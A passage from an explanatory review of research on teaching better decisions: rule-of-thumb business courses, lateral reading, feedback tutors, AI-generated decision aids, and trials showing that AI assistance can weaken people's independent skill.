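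Drexler and colleagues also tested whether owners needed more help with the material. Trainers visited a random half of the people in each course at their businesses to go over the lessons and check the accounts. The visits did not clearly improve business practices in either group. This suggests that the accounting course needed more than extra practice time, although the sample was too small to be sure.

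### Later trials in Ecuador, India and the Philippines

*Less is More* (Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero, 2019) tried the idea again with 2,408 small businesses in Ecuador that also handled transactions for the bank Banco Pichincha. About two thirds of the owners were women.

The designers of this course found their rules by comparing how successful and less successful owners said they worked. Good managers, for example, tended to pay themselves a salary instead of taking money from the day's sales. In the four-hour course, owners practised with a cash box and play money. They learned to start every day with the same amount in the box, count the cash at closing time, replace only the stock they had sold, and put aside at least a dollar a day for emergencies.

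The course then offered a 30-day challenge. Bank officers, who already visited each business about twice a month, checked whether owners were using the cash box and keeping their records up to date. Owners who completed enough of the tasks got a certificate to display and a chance to win a cash register. More than 90% of those who came to the class took up the challenge, and more than 90% of those passed.

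The bank officers gave a second group conventional training, using a flip chart to teach budgeting, credit and saving for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. A third group had no training. A survey firm interviewed the owners about a year later.

| Compared with no training | Rules | Conventional | Could the difference between the courses be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business practices, in standard deviations | +0.21 | +0.06 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
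| Sales index, in standard deviations | +0.06 | +0.03 | Easily (p = 0.44) |
| Profit index, in standard deviations | +0.08 | +0.01 | Possibly (p = 0.11) |

The rules raised sales by 7.3% and profits by 8.2%, but both effects are only weakly significant. The effect on practices is much clearer. In a direct comparison, the rules improved practices more than the conventional course did, an advantage that Drexler and colleagues could not establish for their whole sample.

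The extra sales may have come from buying better stock. Among owners without training, 37% said they chose stock by what sold well, and teaching the rules raised this share by six percentage points. Owners who learned the rules served no more customers than before, which makes sense because the course did not cover how to attract customers.

Arráiz and colleagues also tested owners' working memory during business hours by asking them to repeat strings of digits. Owners with below-average scores adopted more of the rules than those with above-average scores. In the Dominican Republic, owners who started out with poor practices also gained the most from the simple course. Both results fit the idea that a less demanding method is most useful to people with the least attention to spare, but the evidence that their sales also rose more is weak.

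In the Dominican Republic trial, the gain in sales was largest in bad weeks, but in the Ecuador trial it appeared only on normal and good days. The Ecuadorean course had no effect on reporting errors. So there is good evidence that rules of thumb change how owners run their businesses, but much less evidence that they raise sales.

The results in Ecuador may not be due to simplicity alone. The rules came with a class, a free cash box, a challenge and a prize, and the conventional training had none of these. Arráiz and colleagues randomly assigned the bank's 35 officers rather than individual owners, which makes it easier for groups to differ by chance. Before any training, owners in the rules group already sold about 17% more on a normal day than the control group. Arráiz and colleagues adjusted for this, but groups with more similar sales at the start would have been better.

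A third trial taught the rules through recorded phone messages instead of in a classroom. Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024), in *Heuristics on Call*, sent the messages to small retailers in India and the Philippines once a week for about five months. Each message lasted three or four minutes and was part of a soap opera in which an experienced businesswoman explained how she ran her shop. The lessons began with separating cash and went on to customer credit, stock and suppliers.

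People answered about three quarters of the calls, though fewer picked up as the weeks went by. On average, they listened to around 60% of the material in the Philippines and just under half in India. The airtime cost only about $2 per person in India and $15 in the Philippines.

The messages changed business practices only slightly. In the Philippines, owners who didn't get the messages followed 47% of the recommended practices, and the messages raised this by 1.9 percentage points. In India, they raised it by one point from 36.5%. Cole and colleagues found no effect on sales or profits, but even with almost 6,000 owners in the two countries, their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful gain or a loss. An earlier pilot in India had found no effects at all, and the team had then changed the lessons and how they delivered them.

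This trial had no group with conventional phone lessons, so it can show whether rules help but not whether they help more than theory does. Cole and colleagues cite a review by the economist David McKenzie, who estimated that ordinary business training raises sales and profits by about 5 to 10%. The gains in Ecuador are in the same range. A government that already runs a decent accounting course for educated owners would therefore have little reason to replace it, but one that wants to reach owners with little schooling has a better reason to start with rules.

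Drexler and colleagues also suggest that people who know only rules of thumb may find it hard to adapt when their business changes. A shopkeeper who starts selling on credit, for example, will see less cash in the drawer even if business is booming. To understand why, she needs to know the difference between sales and cash, which the accounting course covered. None of the trials followed owners through a change like this.

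### Leaving the page to check the source

People who want to know whether a website is reliable tend to study the website. They look at its design, its references and its "about" page, all of which its owners control. Professional fact-checkers leave. Lateral reading is the name for their method, because they move sideways to other browser tabs instead of down the page:

1. Before reading an unfamiliar page, find out which person or organisation is behind it.
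2. Open a new tab and search for that name.
3. Look through the results for independent sources, and see what they say about the organisation.
4. Go back to the page only if its source seems worth the time.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the method in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. One task was to compare pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller breakaway group. Both pages looked professional. The fact-checkers looked up the two organisations and all preferred the Academy. Most of the students stayed on the pages and thought the College more reliable, while the historians were divided.

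The historians had difficulty even though evaluating documents is their job. They read the page closely, but the people who made it had every opportunity to make it look good. Lateral reading takes less knowledge and often less time, because the reader can reject a bad source without working through its arguments.

Wineburg and colleagues then had teachers try it in ordinary schools. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022) reports on six 50-minute lessons in the government classes of an urban school district. The 271 pupils who took the lessons improved more at judging whether online material was credible than 228 pupils in similar classes that followed the normal curriculum. The researchers matched classes instead of assigning pupils at random, so some of the difference could be due to the teachers.

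A smaller study shows that the gain can last for a few weeks. In *Improving University Students' Web Savvy* (2019), McGrew and colleagues gave 29 students two 75-minute lessons and compared them with 38 students in other sections of the same course. They tested everyone several weeks before the lessons and again five weeks after. The students who had the lessons were more likely to have improved. But the study included only four classes, and its follow-up was shorter than the 15 weeks over which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer followed their learners.

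In both studies, the pupils knew they were taking a test of how well they could evaluate websites. At home, someone scrolling through a feed has to think to check a source before the method can help. Researchers would need to observe people's ordinary browsing, with their consent, to find out how often they check.

Searching online can also mislead people. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some participants to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, mainly those whose search engines returned low-quality results. When a false story is new, there may be little about it online except other sites repeating it, so a search appears to confirm it.

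This is a serious objection to telling people to "do their own research", but less so to lateral reading. The people in these experiments had no training, and they were trying to check a story. Lateral reading starts with the source, and a dubious website is usually older than its latest article, so others have had time to write about it. Pupils can easily confuse the two kinds of search, though. A pupil who searches for the headline instead of the publisher's name will get the kind of results that misled Aslett's participants, and will probably feel more confident for having checked. A good course therefore has to teach pupils what to type and which results to trust, as well as the habit of opening a new tab.

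### Steps that people can see

All three courses teach people a procedure. A learner can count imaginary patients without knowing probability theory, use two drawers without knowing what working capital is, and check a publisher without knowing anything about the article's subject.

Each step of the simpler methods leaves the learner something to look at, such as a group of 17 patients, an IOU in a drawer or a list of search results. A learner who forgets what comes next can often work it out from there. Forgetting which percentage goes on the bottom of a formula leaves much less to go on, which may be why the students who learned the formula did worse after a few weeks. Having steps can't fully explain why the simpler methods worked better, because Bayes' theorem and bookkeeping consist of steps too. Having something to look at is a plausible explanation, but only a guess, since the simple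 courses also differed from the conventional ones in length, content and examples.

People also have to remember to start the procedure. Bank officers visited the owners in Ecuador to check on their cash boxes, and the retailers in India and the Philippines got a weekly phone call. Opening the cash drawer every day also gives an owner some reminder. A patient may not need to convert a test result until years after the course, when nobody is likely to prompt them.

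## Teaching by feedback on how people decide

The courses on test results, business accounts and online sources taught the steps of a procedure. Callaway and colleagues instead built a computer tutor that lets people practise a decision and corrects them whenever they look at the wrong information or stop looking at the wrong time, so they can pick up the strategy without being told it.

### Why experience is often a poor teacher

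People can also improve by practising without a tutor, but only if they get accurate feedback soon enough to learn from it. Callaway and colleagues name investing, college admissions and the diagnosis of mental disorders as fields where people don't get such feedback. An investor may wait years for a result and still not know whether it came from skill or luck. An admissions officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

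Even a prompt, accurate result can be a poor guide to whether the strategy was good. In the web game, players can pay $1 to see what a location holds before they choose a path. Someone who picks a path without looking at anything still reaches a destination with a gain half of the time. After a few lucky rounds, that player has little reason to start looking.

Some kinds of experience do teach people how to decide. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied people who could either follow moral rules or weigh costs and benefits. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, participants came to rely more on whichever approach produced better consequences in their version of the experiment, without being aware of it. The change also appeared in their answers to a questionnaire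 about utilitarian views. But they had only two broad approaches to compare, whereas a player in the web game must find a good strategy among a huge number.

The tutor therefore gives metacognitive feedback, which addresses how a person is deciding rather than what they chose. For example, a manager who picks a bad project would learn that they had asked the wrong expert, not just that another project was better.

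### How the tutor works

The computer records every click in the web game. After each one, and again when the player starts to move, the tutor does the following:

1. It looks up the value of every step the player could have taken at that point, including stopping.
2. It compares the player's step with the best one.
3. If the player's step was worse, it makes the player wait.
4. It highlights the locations that the player should have looked at, or displays a message that they should have stopped looking.

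The size of the mistake is:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Here b is what the player knew, c is the step they took, and Q is the value that the computer gave each step when it worked out the best strategy. The maximum is over all the steps c′ that were available. The tutor then turns the loss into a waiting time:

delay in seconds = 2 + a × loss

Callaway and colleagues set *a*, the waiting time per dollar of expected loss, so that a player who moves without first looking at anything has to wait 42 seconds. The best strategy earns about $40 in this game and a random path earns nothing on average, so *a* is about one second per dollar.

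For a player who has found +24 but no +48, with two destinations still unseen, looking again is worth 8.75 more than stopping, so a player who stops there waits nearly 11 seconds. Clicking on the wrong location, or clicking again after finding +48, wastes at most the $1 fee, so the wait is never longer than about three seconds. Only people who stop too early therefore get long delays. Someone who looks in the wrong place must learn mainly from the highlighted locations, or from many short delays.

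The method comes from robotics, where engineers speed up learning by rewarding a robot for each useful step instead of only for the final result. Callaway and colleagues believe people learn decision strategies partly by similar trial and error. If so, an annoying wait right after a bad step should make people less likely to repeat it.

### Results in the web game

In their first experiment, Callaway and colleagues had 151 people play ten practice rounds, then 20 test rounds in which nobody got feedback. A third practised with the tutor and a third on their own. The rest got feedback only on the direction in which they moved, with the same kind of delays and messages as the tutor used. Another experiment, with 179 people, used the version of the game in which large gains and losses can be anywhere. A score of 0 means someone did no better than picking paths at random, and 100 is the score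 of the best strategy.

| Feedback during practice | Web game | Version without an obvious structure |
|---|---|---|
| On how people decided | 94.4 | 77.2 |
| On what they chose | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| None | 77.0 | 59.0 |

In both games, the tutor's group did significantly better than each of the other groups. Feedback on choices was no more useful than no feedback, probably because it reflects luck as well as skill. It was based on which direction was best given all the hidden values, including those people had good reason not to pay to see. A player who followed the best strategy by finding +48 and going straight there could still learn that another direction would have been better.

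In the first game, people trained by the tutor looked at a destination first in 97.7% of the test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who practised alone. In a statistical analysis, this habit accounted for the tutor's whole advantage. Most scores were either high or low, with few in between, and many people who practised alone found the habit themselves. The tutor therefore seems to have helped mainly by teaching it to people who would otherwise have missed it.

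The strategy can be stated in one sentence: look at the destinations first, and stop when you find +48. None of the three groups was told this, so the experiment shows that this kind of feedback is better than practice, but not that it is better than telling people what to do.

The best strategy for the second game is much harder to put into words, which makes the game a better test of the method. After training with the tutor, people used a strategy close to the best one about 17% of the time, compared with 0.6% after practising alone. In those rounds, they looked for a first step with a gain, checked the destinations beyond it, and repeated this until they found a path that was good at both ends. The feedback improved people's decisions, but they still used other strategies in most rounds and finished well short of 100.

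### Is it the delay or the information?

The tutor both makes people wait and shows them what they should have done. To find out which of these matters, Callaway and colleagues divided 417 people into four groups and gave them feedback with both parts, one part or neither. They scored as follows in the original web game:

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the best step | 75.8 | 77.7 |
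| Information about the best step | 71.8 | 87.5 |

Only the group that got both did significantly better than the group that got neither. Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts are important and that the delay is "especially critical".

The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Adding the delay to the information raised the score by 15.7 points, and adding the information to the delay raised it by 9.8. People who got only the delay therefore scored 5.9 points higher than those who got only the information. This is weak evidence that the delay matters more, because judging by the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. The evidence that the two parts need each other is somewhat stronger, though still not conclusive. Together they raised the score by nearly 14 points more than the sum of their separate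 effects.

The experiment also did not separate the effect of the delay penalty from the effect of having more time to study the information. The information stayed on the screen for only one second without the penalty, but for the whole wait with it. People may have learned more because they had this extra time, not because waiting was unpleasant. Researchers could test this by showing the information for longer without presenting the extra time as a penalty. If that worked equally well, designers could drop the penalty, which would make such a tutor more appealing to people who are free to stop using it.

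### Demonstrations for longer plans

The tutor needs the value of every possible click, and calculating these values exactly takes too long for larger problems. Consul and colleagues therefore taught their strategies by demonstration. They cite earlier research in which videos of the best clicks worked as well as immediate feedback.

The first experiment had 168 participants, who planned flights to one of ten destinations, four to six steps away. One group watched ten demonstrations of the computed strategy. Three showed how to choose a destination, three showed how to plan the route there, and four combined the two. In a second experiment, 169 people played the game in which every route passes through a location with a 10% chance of losing 1,500 points.

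| Training | Ten destinations | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the computed strategy | 204 | −27 |
| Practice alone | 177 | −103 |
| Feedback tutor on a three-step game | 167 | −108 |

Demonstrations worked significantly better than the other kinds of training in both games, but this doesn't mean that they are better than feedback, because the feedback group had to practise on a much smaller game than the one in the test. The computer couldn't work out feedback for the full game. Another group in the first experiment watched demonstrations on a version with only two destinations, and also did no better than people who practised alone. It may matter more that people see the strategy used on the task they will face. But practice on a small game can help, since Callaway and colleagues found that their tutor's training carried over to a five-step flight game.

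In the second game, even people who had seen the right demonstrations lost points on average, while the computed strategy gains about 50 points. Consul and colleagues conclude that participants did not fully understand the strategy from demonstrations alone. A demonstration shows which location to check but not why. Someone who watches the computer check one location and then switch to another destination has to guess what it would have done if the location had been safe.

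Another group watched demonstrations of a strategy that never changed destination after finding the large loss. They scored −94, which was not significantly better than practising alone. So the demonstrations helped only when they showed the change of destination.

### Starting small

A learner who can click on any of 60 locations will make many mistakes before finding the best one, and will sit through a delay after each. In *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024) tried to avoid this with shaping, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner used to train animals. The teacher begins with a very easy version of the task and makes it more like the real one as the learner improves.

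Their game was again about planning flights, but each click gave only a noisy estimate of what an airport was worth. Learners began with eight airports and a choice between two clicks, one of which was always the best available. They moved on to 16 airports with three choices, then 30 with four, and finally all 60. At each size, they watched one demonstration and played two rounds with feedback. If they chose to stop looking too early, they had to wait and then carry on, so everyone saw the whole strategy.

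Heindrich and colleagues recruited 330 people and included two control groups. One practised the same series of games without help. The other had a dummy tutor that offered random choices and gave random feedback, so its users learned about the layout of the game but not the strategy.

The median score was 22.7 with the real tutor, 14.1 with the dummy tutor and 11.5 with practice alone. The difference between the two control groups could easily be due to chance. People trained by the real tutor did about as well as the computed strategy, which scored 22.4 on the same problems.

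That is less impressive than it sounds, because the tutor taught an early version of the strategy, and a later version scores about 5.6 points more. People also reached this score even though only about a third of their clicks matched the strategy. Their most common mistake was to look at too many destinations before settling on one. Each look lowered their score by only about 0.05 points, so this did little damage, but it would have done more in a game with a larger penalty for looking.

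### What people learn and what they drop

Heindrich and Lieder used a similar schedule to teach their five-question rule for choosing a project. Learners started with two projects and one question to click on. Next they practised choosing between criteria, then between experts, then between both at once. The last three of the ten practice problems had all five projects and nine questions to choose from.

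The experiment had 301 participants. As before, one group practised alone and another got random feedback. On a scale where asking questions at random scores 0, people trained by the tutor scored 0.33, compared with −0.02 for those who practised alone and 0.02 for those who got random feedback. The tutor's advantage over either group was about a third of a standard deviation. The computed rule scored 1.17, so people trained by the tutor achieved just over a quarter of the gain possible from following it.

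Heindrich and Lieder also checked which parts of the rule people used in the test:

| | With the tutor | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| First asked one of the two most reliable experts | 73% | 43% |
| First asked about the most important criterion | 64% | 43% |
| Did both | 56% | 33% |
| Moved to another project after a rating below 5 | 65% | 65% |
| Asked for a second opinion after a rating of 5 | 11% | 7% |
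| All questions that matched the rule | 43% | 25% |

The tutor taught many people where to start. It did not change how often they moved on after a disappointing rating, and hardly anyone learned to ask for a second opinion.

The flight game produced a similar pattern. With the tutor, 84% of people began by looking at a destination, compared with 23% of those who practised alone. But the computed strategy sometimes involves looking at the same airport again to get a better estimate, and people rarely learned when to do this. On a measure of how often they got this right, people averaged 0.18 with the tutor and 0.08 without it, and the median was zero in every group.

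In both games, people learned what to look at first but not when to check the same thing twice. They may have felt that paying again for information they already had was a waste of money. Another possible reason in the project game is that learners probably had few chances to practise getting a second opinion, because the rule calls for one only after the highest possible rating, which most first questions don't produce. Designers could test this by making top ratings more common during practice.

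It is harder to tell how much skipping the second opinion lowers people's scores. In the flight game, people matched the computed strategy's score without it. In the project game they fell far short, but nearly half of them also started with the wrong question, which alone would have lowered their scores. A designer could find out by simulating the rule without the second opinion. If the shorter rule scored almost as well, it would be the better one to teach.

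### Guided reflection

A tutor of this kind can correct only the steps that a computer can record. Callaway and colleagues suggest adding feedback to the software that recruiters or admissions officers use to read applications, so it could warn someone who looks at an applicant's gender before their qualifications. But people make many decisions in their heads, and nobody has computed a best strategy for most of those.

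Asking people to think about how they decide is an easier alternative, because the person asking doesn't need to know the answer. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies* (Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 257 people who played 21 rounds of a five-step version of the web game. After every third round, half of them wrote answers to questions about how they had planned, how well it had worked, what they had learned from it and how they would plan in the next rounds. The rest either answered questions about topics such as food and books or just kept playing.

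Becker and colleagues inferred each player's strategy from their clicks and calculated what that strategy would earn on average, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. People who reflected used strategies worth 24.5 points, compared with 20.9 for the others. Their actual scores were only 1.4 points higher. They skipped planning altogether in 23% of the rounds, versus 37% for the others.

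Almost all of the benefit came from the first set of questions. Over the next three rounds, people who reflected improved by 2.9 points a round, compared with 0.9 for the others. After that, the two groups improved at the same rate. Reflection helped most when people had planned badly at first, and it worked about equally well whether or not they generally enjoyed thinking.

Some of this gain may have come from a hint. The questions began by asking people to reflect on their "planning success", which could have made those who had never clicked on anything realise that they were supposed to plan. The control group's questions, about food and books, contained no such hint. A fairer control group would have got the same reminder to plan without being asked to analyse what they had done.

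Reflection questions are easy for a designer to add, but answering them takes learners time. People who answered the questions took about 30 minutes to finish, while those who only played took less than 13. In 30 minutes, the second group could have played more than twice as many rounds, and they were still improving at the end. Becker and colleagues did not test whether that extra practice would have helped as much as the questions did.

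The participants also had good feedback to reflect on. They knew their score after every round, and each set of questions began with their average scores for the last three rounds and the three before that. By contrast, an investor who asks the same questions after a good year can't tell whether the result came from skill or luck.

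## Giving people written instructions or an aid to consult

A tutor trained people to choose projects with a rule that called for a second opinion, but few of them learned to ask for one. A decision aid avoids this problem by keeping the strategy in view while the person decides, so it works immediately and nobody has to memorize the steps. But someone who reads the steps off a card may decide no better than before once the card is gone, which would make the aid only a short-term boost.

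### Turning a computed strategy into a flowchart

The computer's best strategy for the web game is a list of values for every possible click in millions of situations, which nobody could follow. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, developed a program called AI-Interpret that imitates such a strategy with a short logical rule. It works like this:

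1. The program runs the best strategy for 64 rounds and records each click, along with what the player would have known at the time.
2. It describes the clicks with yes-or-no statements, such as "this location is still unseen" or "the last value was +48". It has 14,206 of these statements to choose from.
3. It groups similar clicks and searches for a rule, with at most five conditions in a row, that fits the strategy's clicks but not worse ones.
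4. It tries the rule out in 100,000 simulated rounds. If the rule earns at least 70% as much as the best strategy, the search ends. If not, the program sets aside the group of clicks that it has described least well and tries again.

For the web game, the resulting rule is to look at the destinations until one shows +48 and then stop. Following this rule earns 98% as much as the best strategy. In a version with the largest values at the first step, the program's rule earns 94%. In the version where large gains and losses can be anywhere, it earns only 75%, because the best strategy there is much more complicated.

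Leaving out awkward examples was essential. An earlier method that had to describe every example found no rule for the second and third versions when it had 64 or more rounds to learn from.

Skirzyński and colleagues did the final step by hand, rewording the conditions as questions, arranging them in a flowchart and improving the wording after pilot tests. A player picks a location, answers the questions about it and ends at either "Click it" or "Don't click it".

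### What the flowcharts achieved

Skirzyński and colleagues tested 422 people, comparing those who had each flowchart with a group that had none. The scores below are medians, as a percentage of what the best strategy earns.

| Where the largest values are | Score without flowchart | Score with flowchart | Clicks that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the destinations | 83% | 92% | 47% without, 74% with |
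| At the first step | 76% | 81% | 45% without, 66% with |
| Anywhere | 43% | 67% | 34% without, 54% with |

The gain in the middle row could easily be due to chance. Most people look at the next step first anyway, which is right in that version, so there was little for the flowchart to improve. It helped most in the third version, where people's own strategies were poor. But those players first needed long practice with the chart's terms, and their sessions averaged 51 minutes, compared with about ten for the others.

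The flowchart groups earned their bonuses for following the chart, while the other groups earned theirs for scoring well. The clicks that matched the charts therefore show that people could follow them, not that they would choose to. The flowchart groups' higher scores are more convincing, because those groups were not paid for scoring well.

In a fourth experiment, with 440 people, the median score was 20.1 points with flowcharts and 14.3 with feedback on which direction players should have moved. Such feedback was a weak baseline, since it had worked no better than practice in Callaway and colleagues' experiments. People trained by the tutor in those experiments scored at least as well as people with flowcharts, and without any help during the test. This comparison is only rough, because the experiments used different people and procedures.

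### From flowchart to sentences

A flowchart of this kind can be tiresome to use because it tells people whether a step they are considering is good, but they have to think of the step themselves. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) wrote a second program that turns the logical rule into an ordered list of instructions. The program checks the recorded clicks to see which part of the rule applies first, finds the condition that ends each part, and removes conditions that add nothing. Then it fills in sentence templates using a dictionary for the situation, so a destination in the web game can become, for example, a distant hotel or an interest rate many years ahead.

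For planning a road trip, the program told people to "look up the prices of the most distant hotels" that they had not yet checked, and to repeat this until they had checked them all or found the lowest possible price.

Before building the program, Becker and colleagues tested whether sentences are easier to follow than a flowchart. They gave 42 people one or the other, with colours in place of technical terms. People with sentences made the right clicks 85% of the time, compared with 69% for those with the flowchart, and took 21 seconds a round instead of 32. Their clicks would also have earned slightly more, but that difference was not significant. Becker and colleagues wrote these sentences by hand, so the experiment supports using sentences but did not test the program.

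### Planning a trip and choosing a mortgage

In the main experiment, 109 people each played eight rounds of two tasks. About half of them saw advice at the top of the screen, written in the program's own sentences, which they could ignore.

In the road trip task, people had to reach a city with an airport and pay for a hotel at every stop. Looking up a price cost $10. Most airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, but one cost $20, and everyone's instructions included this fact. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45, so the choice of airport mattered far more than the route.

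In the mortgage task, people chose one of three loans and could see up to three interest rates for free. Each loan had one rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the last 25. The loan whose rates fell over time was always the cheapest.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 47% | 81% |
| Early looks at the long-term interest rates | 51% | 83% |
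| Road trip score, in points | 237 | 276 |
| Early looks at airport hotels | 35% | 64% |
| Road trip looks that matched the strategy | 28% | 50% |

These differences are all statistically significant, but the mortgage task was almost bound to favour the advice. If every year counts equally, the loan with falling rates costs about 0.7% a year on average and the one with rising rates about 2.3%. Anyone who looked at the three long-term rates could see which loan to take. Real borrowers owe the most in the early years, so early rates matter more to them than they did in this task.

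The road trip advice was less successful, since half of people's looks still didn't match it. Across both tasks, in the rounds where people departed from the advice, they began with the nearest information 35% of the time and looked at nothing 21% of the time. In another 31% of these rounds, they started correctly and then strayed, usually at the second look. Keeping instructions on the screen means people don't have to remember them, but they still have to read and believe them.

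### When the aid is gone

Becker and colleagues did not test people after taking the advice away. They describe two ways the advice might have worked. People may have understood why distant prices matter most, or they may simply have done as they were told. The experiment can't distinguish between these, and only people who understood the idea would have gained a skill they could use again.

Trials of AI assistants have tested how people do once the assistant is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reported three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Some practised fractions or reading comprehension with OpenAI's GPT-5 beside the task, while others practised alone. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After about ten minutes, the researchers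 removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three test questions.

| | Correct after practice with AI | Correct after practice alone | Skipped, with AI | Skipped, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The second trial tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. That gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

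These gaps don't prove that the AI made anyone worse at fractions. The other group had solved 11 or 12 problems unaided just before the test, so the AI users may only have missed some useful practice. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI for help, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

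Other evidence is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period may explain the drop. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor any learning after AI help.

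Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that a practice pattern linked to AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

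### Help that leaves people some of the work

How people use an AI assistant seems to matter a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised alone. Both groups of AI users had done about equally well before they had access to the AI.

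Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
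| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises better evidence from a 2025 high-school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better than pupils without AI during practice, but worse once the AI was removed. A tutor version with built-in support for learning prevented most of this harm.

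Written decision aids may do less damage than an assistant that supplies answers. Someone following the road trip advice, for example, still has to look up the prices, compare them and decide when to stop. But people can follow those steps without thinking about why they work. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a demanding test of what people have learned, in which they judge new claims on unfamiliar topics months later, without the assistant.

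### Whether to teach at all

The computer that discovers a strategy can usually carry it out better than the people who learn it. Even with the flowchart, people playing the web game earned less than they would have by following the best strategy. A program that could see all the interest rates would choose the cheapest mortgage every time, while people chose it 81% of the time. If only the quality of the decision mattered, it would make sense to let the software decide.

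Becker and colleagues give two reasons for teaching people anyway. Doctors and judges will remain responsible for some decisions for ethical reasons, and many other decisions depend on personal values. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people can tell a computer what they value. Skirzyński and colleagues themselves express an investor's preferences as a formula, with a weight of 0.4 for returns, −0.2 for charges and −0.3 for how long the money is tied up. Software could apply those weights to thousands of funds. But the investor still has to choose the weights, and may need to compare some funds first to know what they should be.

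Another reason is that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high, as Anthropic argues in its account of the programming trial. The trial suggests that relying heavily on AI may weaken this skill. The trial used GPT-4o, an older model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, which need fewer instructions, but agents also save more time, which makes delegation more tempting.

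Human oversight can also do harm. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a radiologist who disagrees with an AI that is more accurate than most experienced doctors. People in this position often make the final decision worse by trying to improve it. A little training could add to the problem if it gives them the confidence to overrule the AI without teaching them when to do so. The case for teaching people to supervise AI therefore depends on whether they can learn to spot its mistakes, which is a different skill from doing the task themselves.

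Some skills are also needed for learning others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra. This is a good argument for teaching children fractions, but it applies less to an adult choosing a mortgage.

AI could also do some of the teaching, which is the subject of Herzog and Franklin's *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* (2024). AI-Interpret, for example, produces a rule that people can read, question and perhaps remember. But *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises the possibility that an explanation may improve an immediate decision without teaching anything. It cites a review of 241 papers on AI explanations, 32% of which included no evaluation.

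*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that ordinary records of AI use reveal much more about how people use the skills they already have than about whether they are gaining new ones. So a hospital that wants its doctors to be able to overrule an AI would have to test them without it from time to time. Someone who takes out two mortgages in a lifetime has less need to learn to choose one unaided, and could reasonably rely on a good comparison tool.

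## Testing whether the gain lasts and carries over

Someone who learns to compare mortgages in an online experiment may not take one out for years. By then the loans will look different and nobody will remind them of the experiment. In most trials of tutors and decision aids, researchers tested people within minutes of the training or while the advice was still on the screen. To find out whether a boost leaves a lasting skill, they also have to measure retention (how much of the gain remains after a delay) and transfer (the use of the skill on a new problem).

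### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near if the new problem resembles the training task, and far if it looks different but has the same underlying structure. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the dispute has lasted because researchers compared unlike cases. They propose nine dimensions on which transfer can be near or far. Six of these describe the context, and the table applies them to someone who learned in a statistics class to convert a medical test's percentages into counts.

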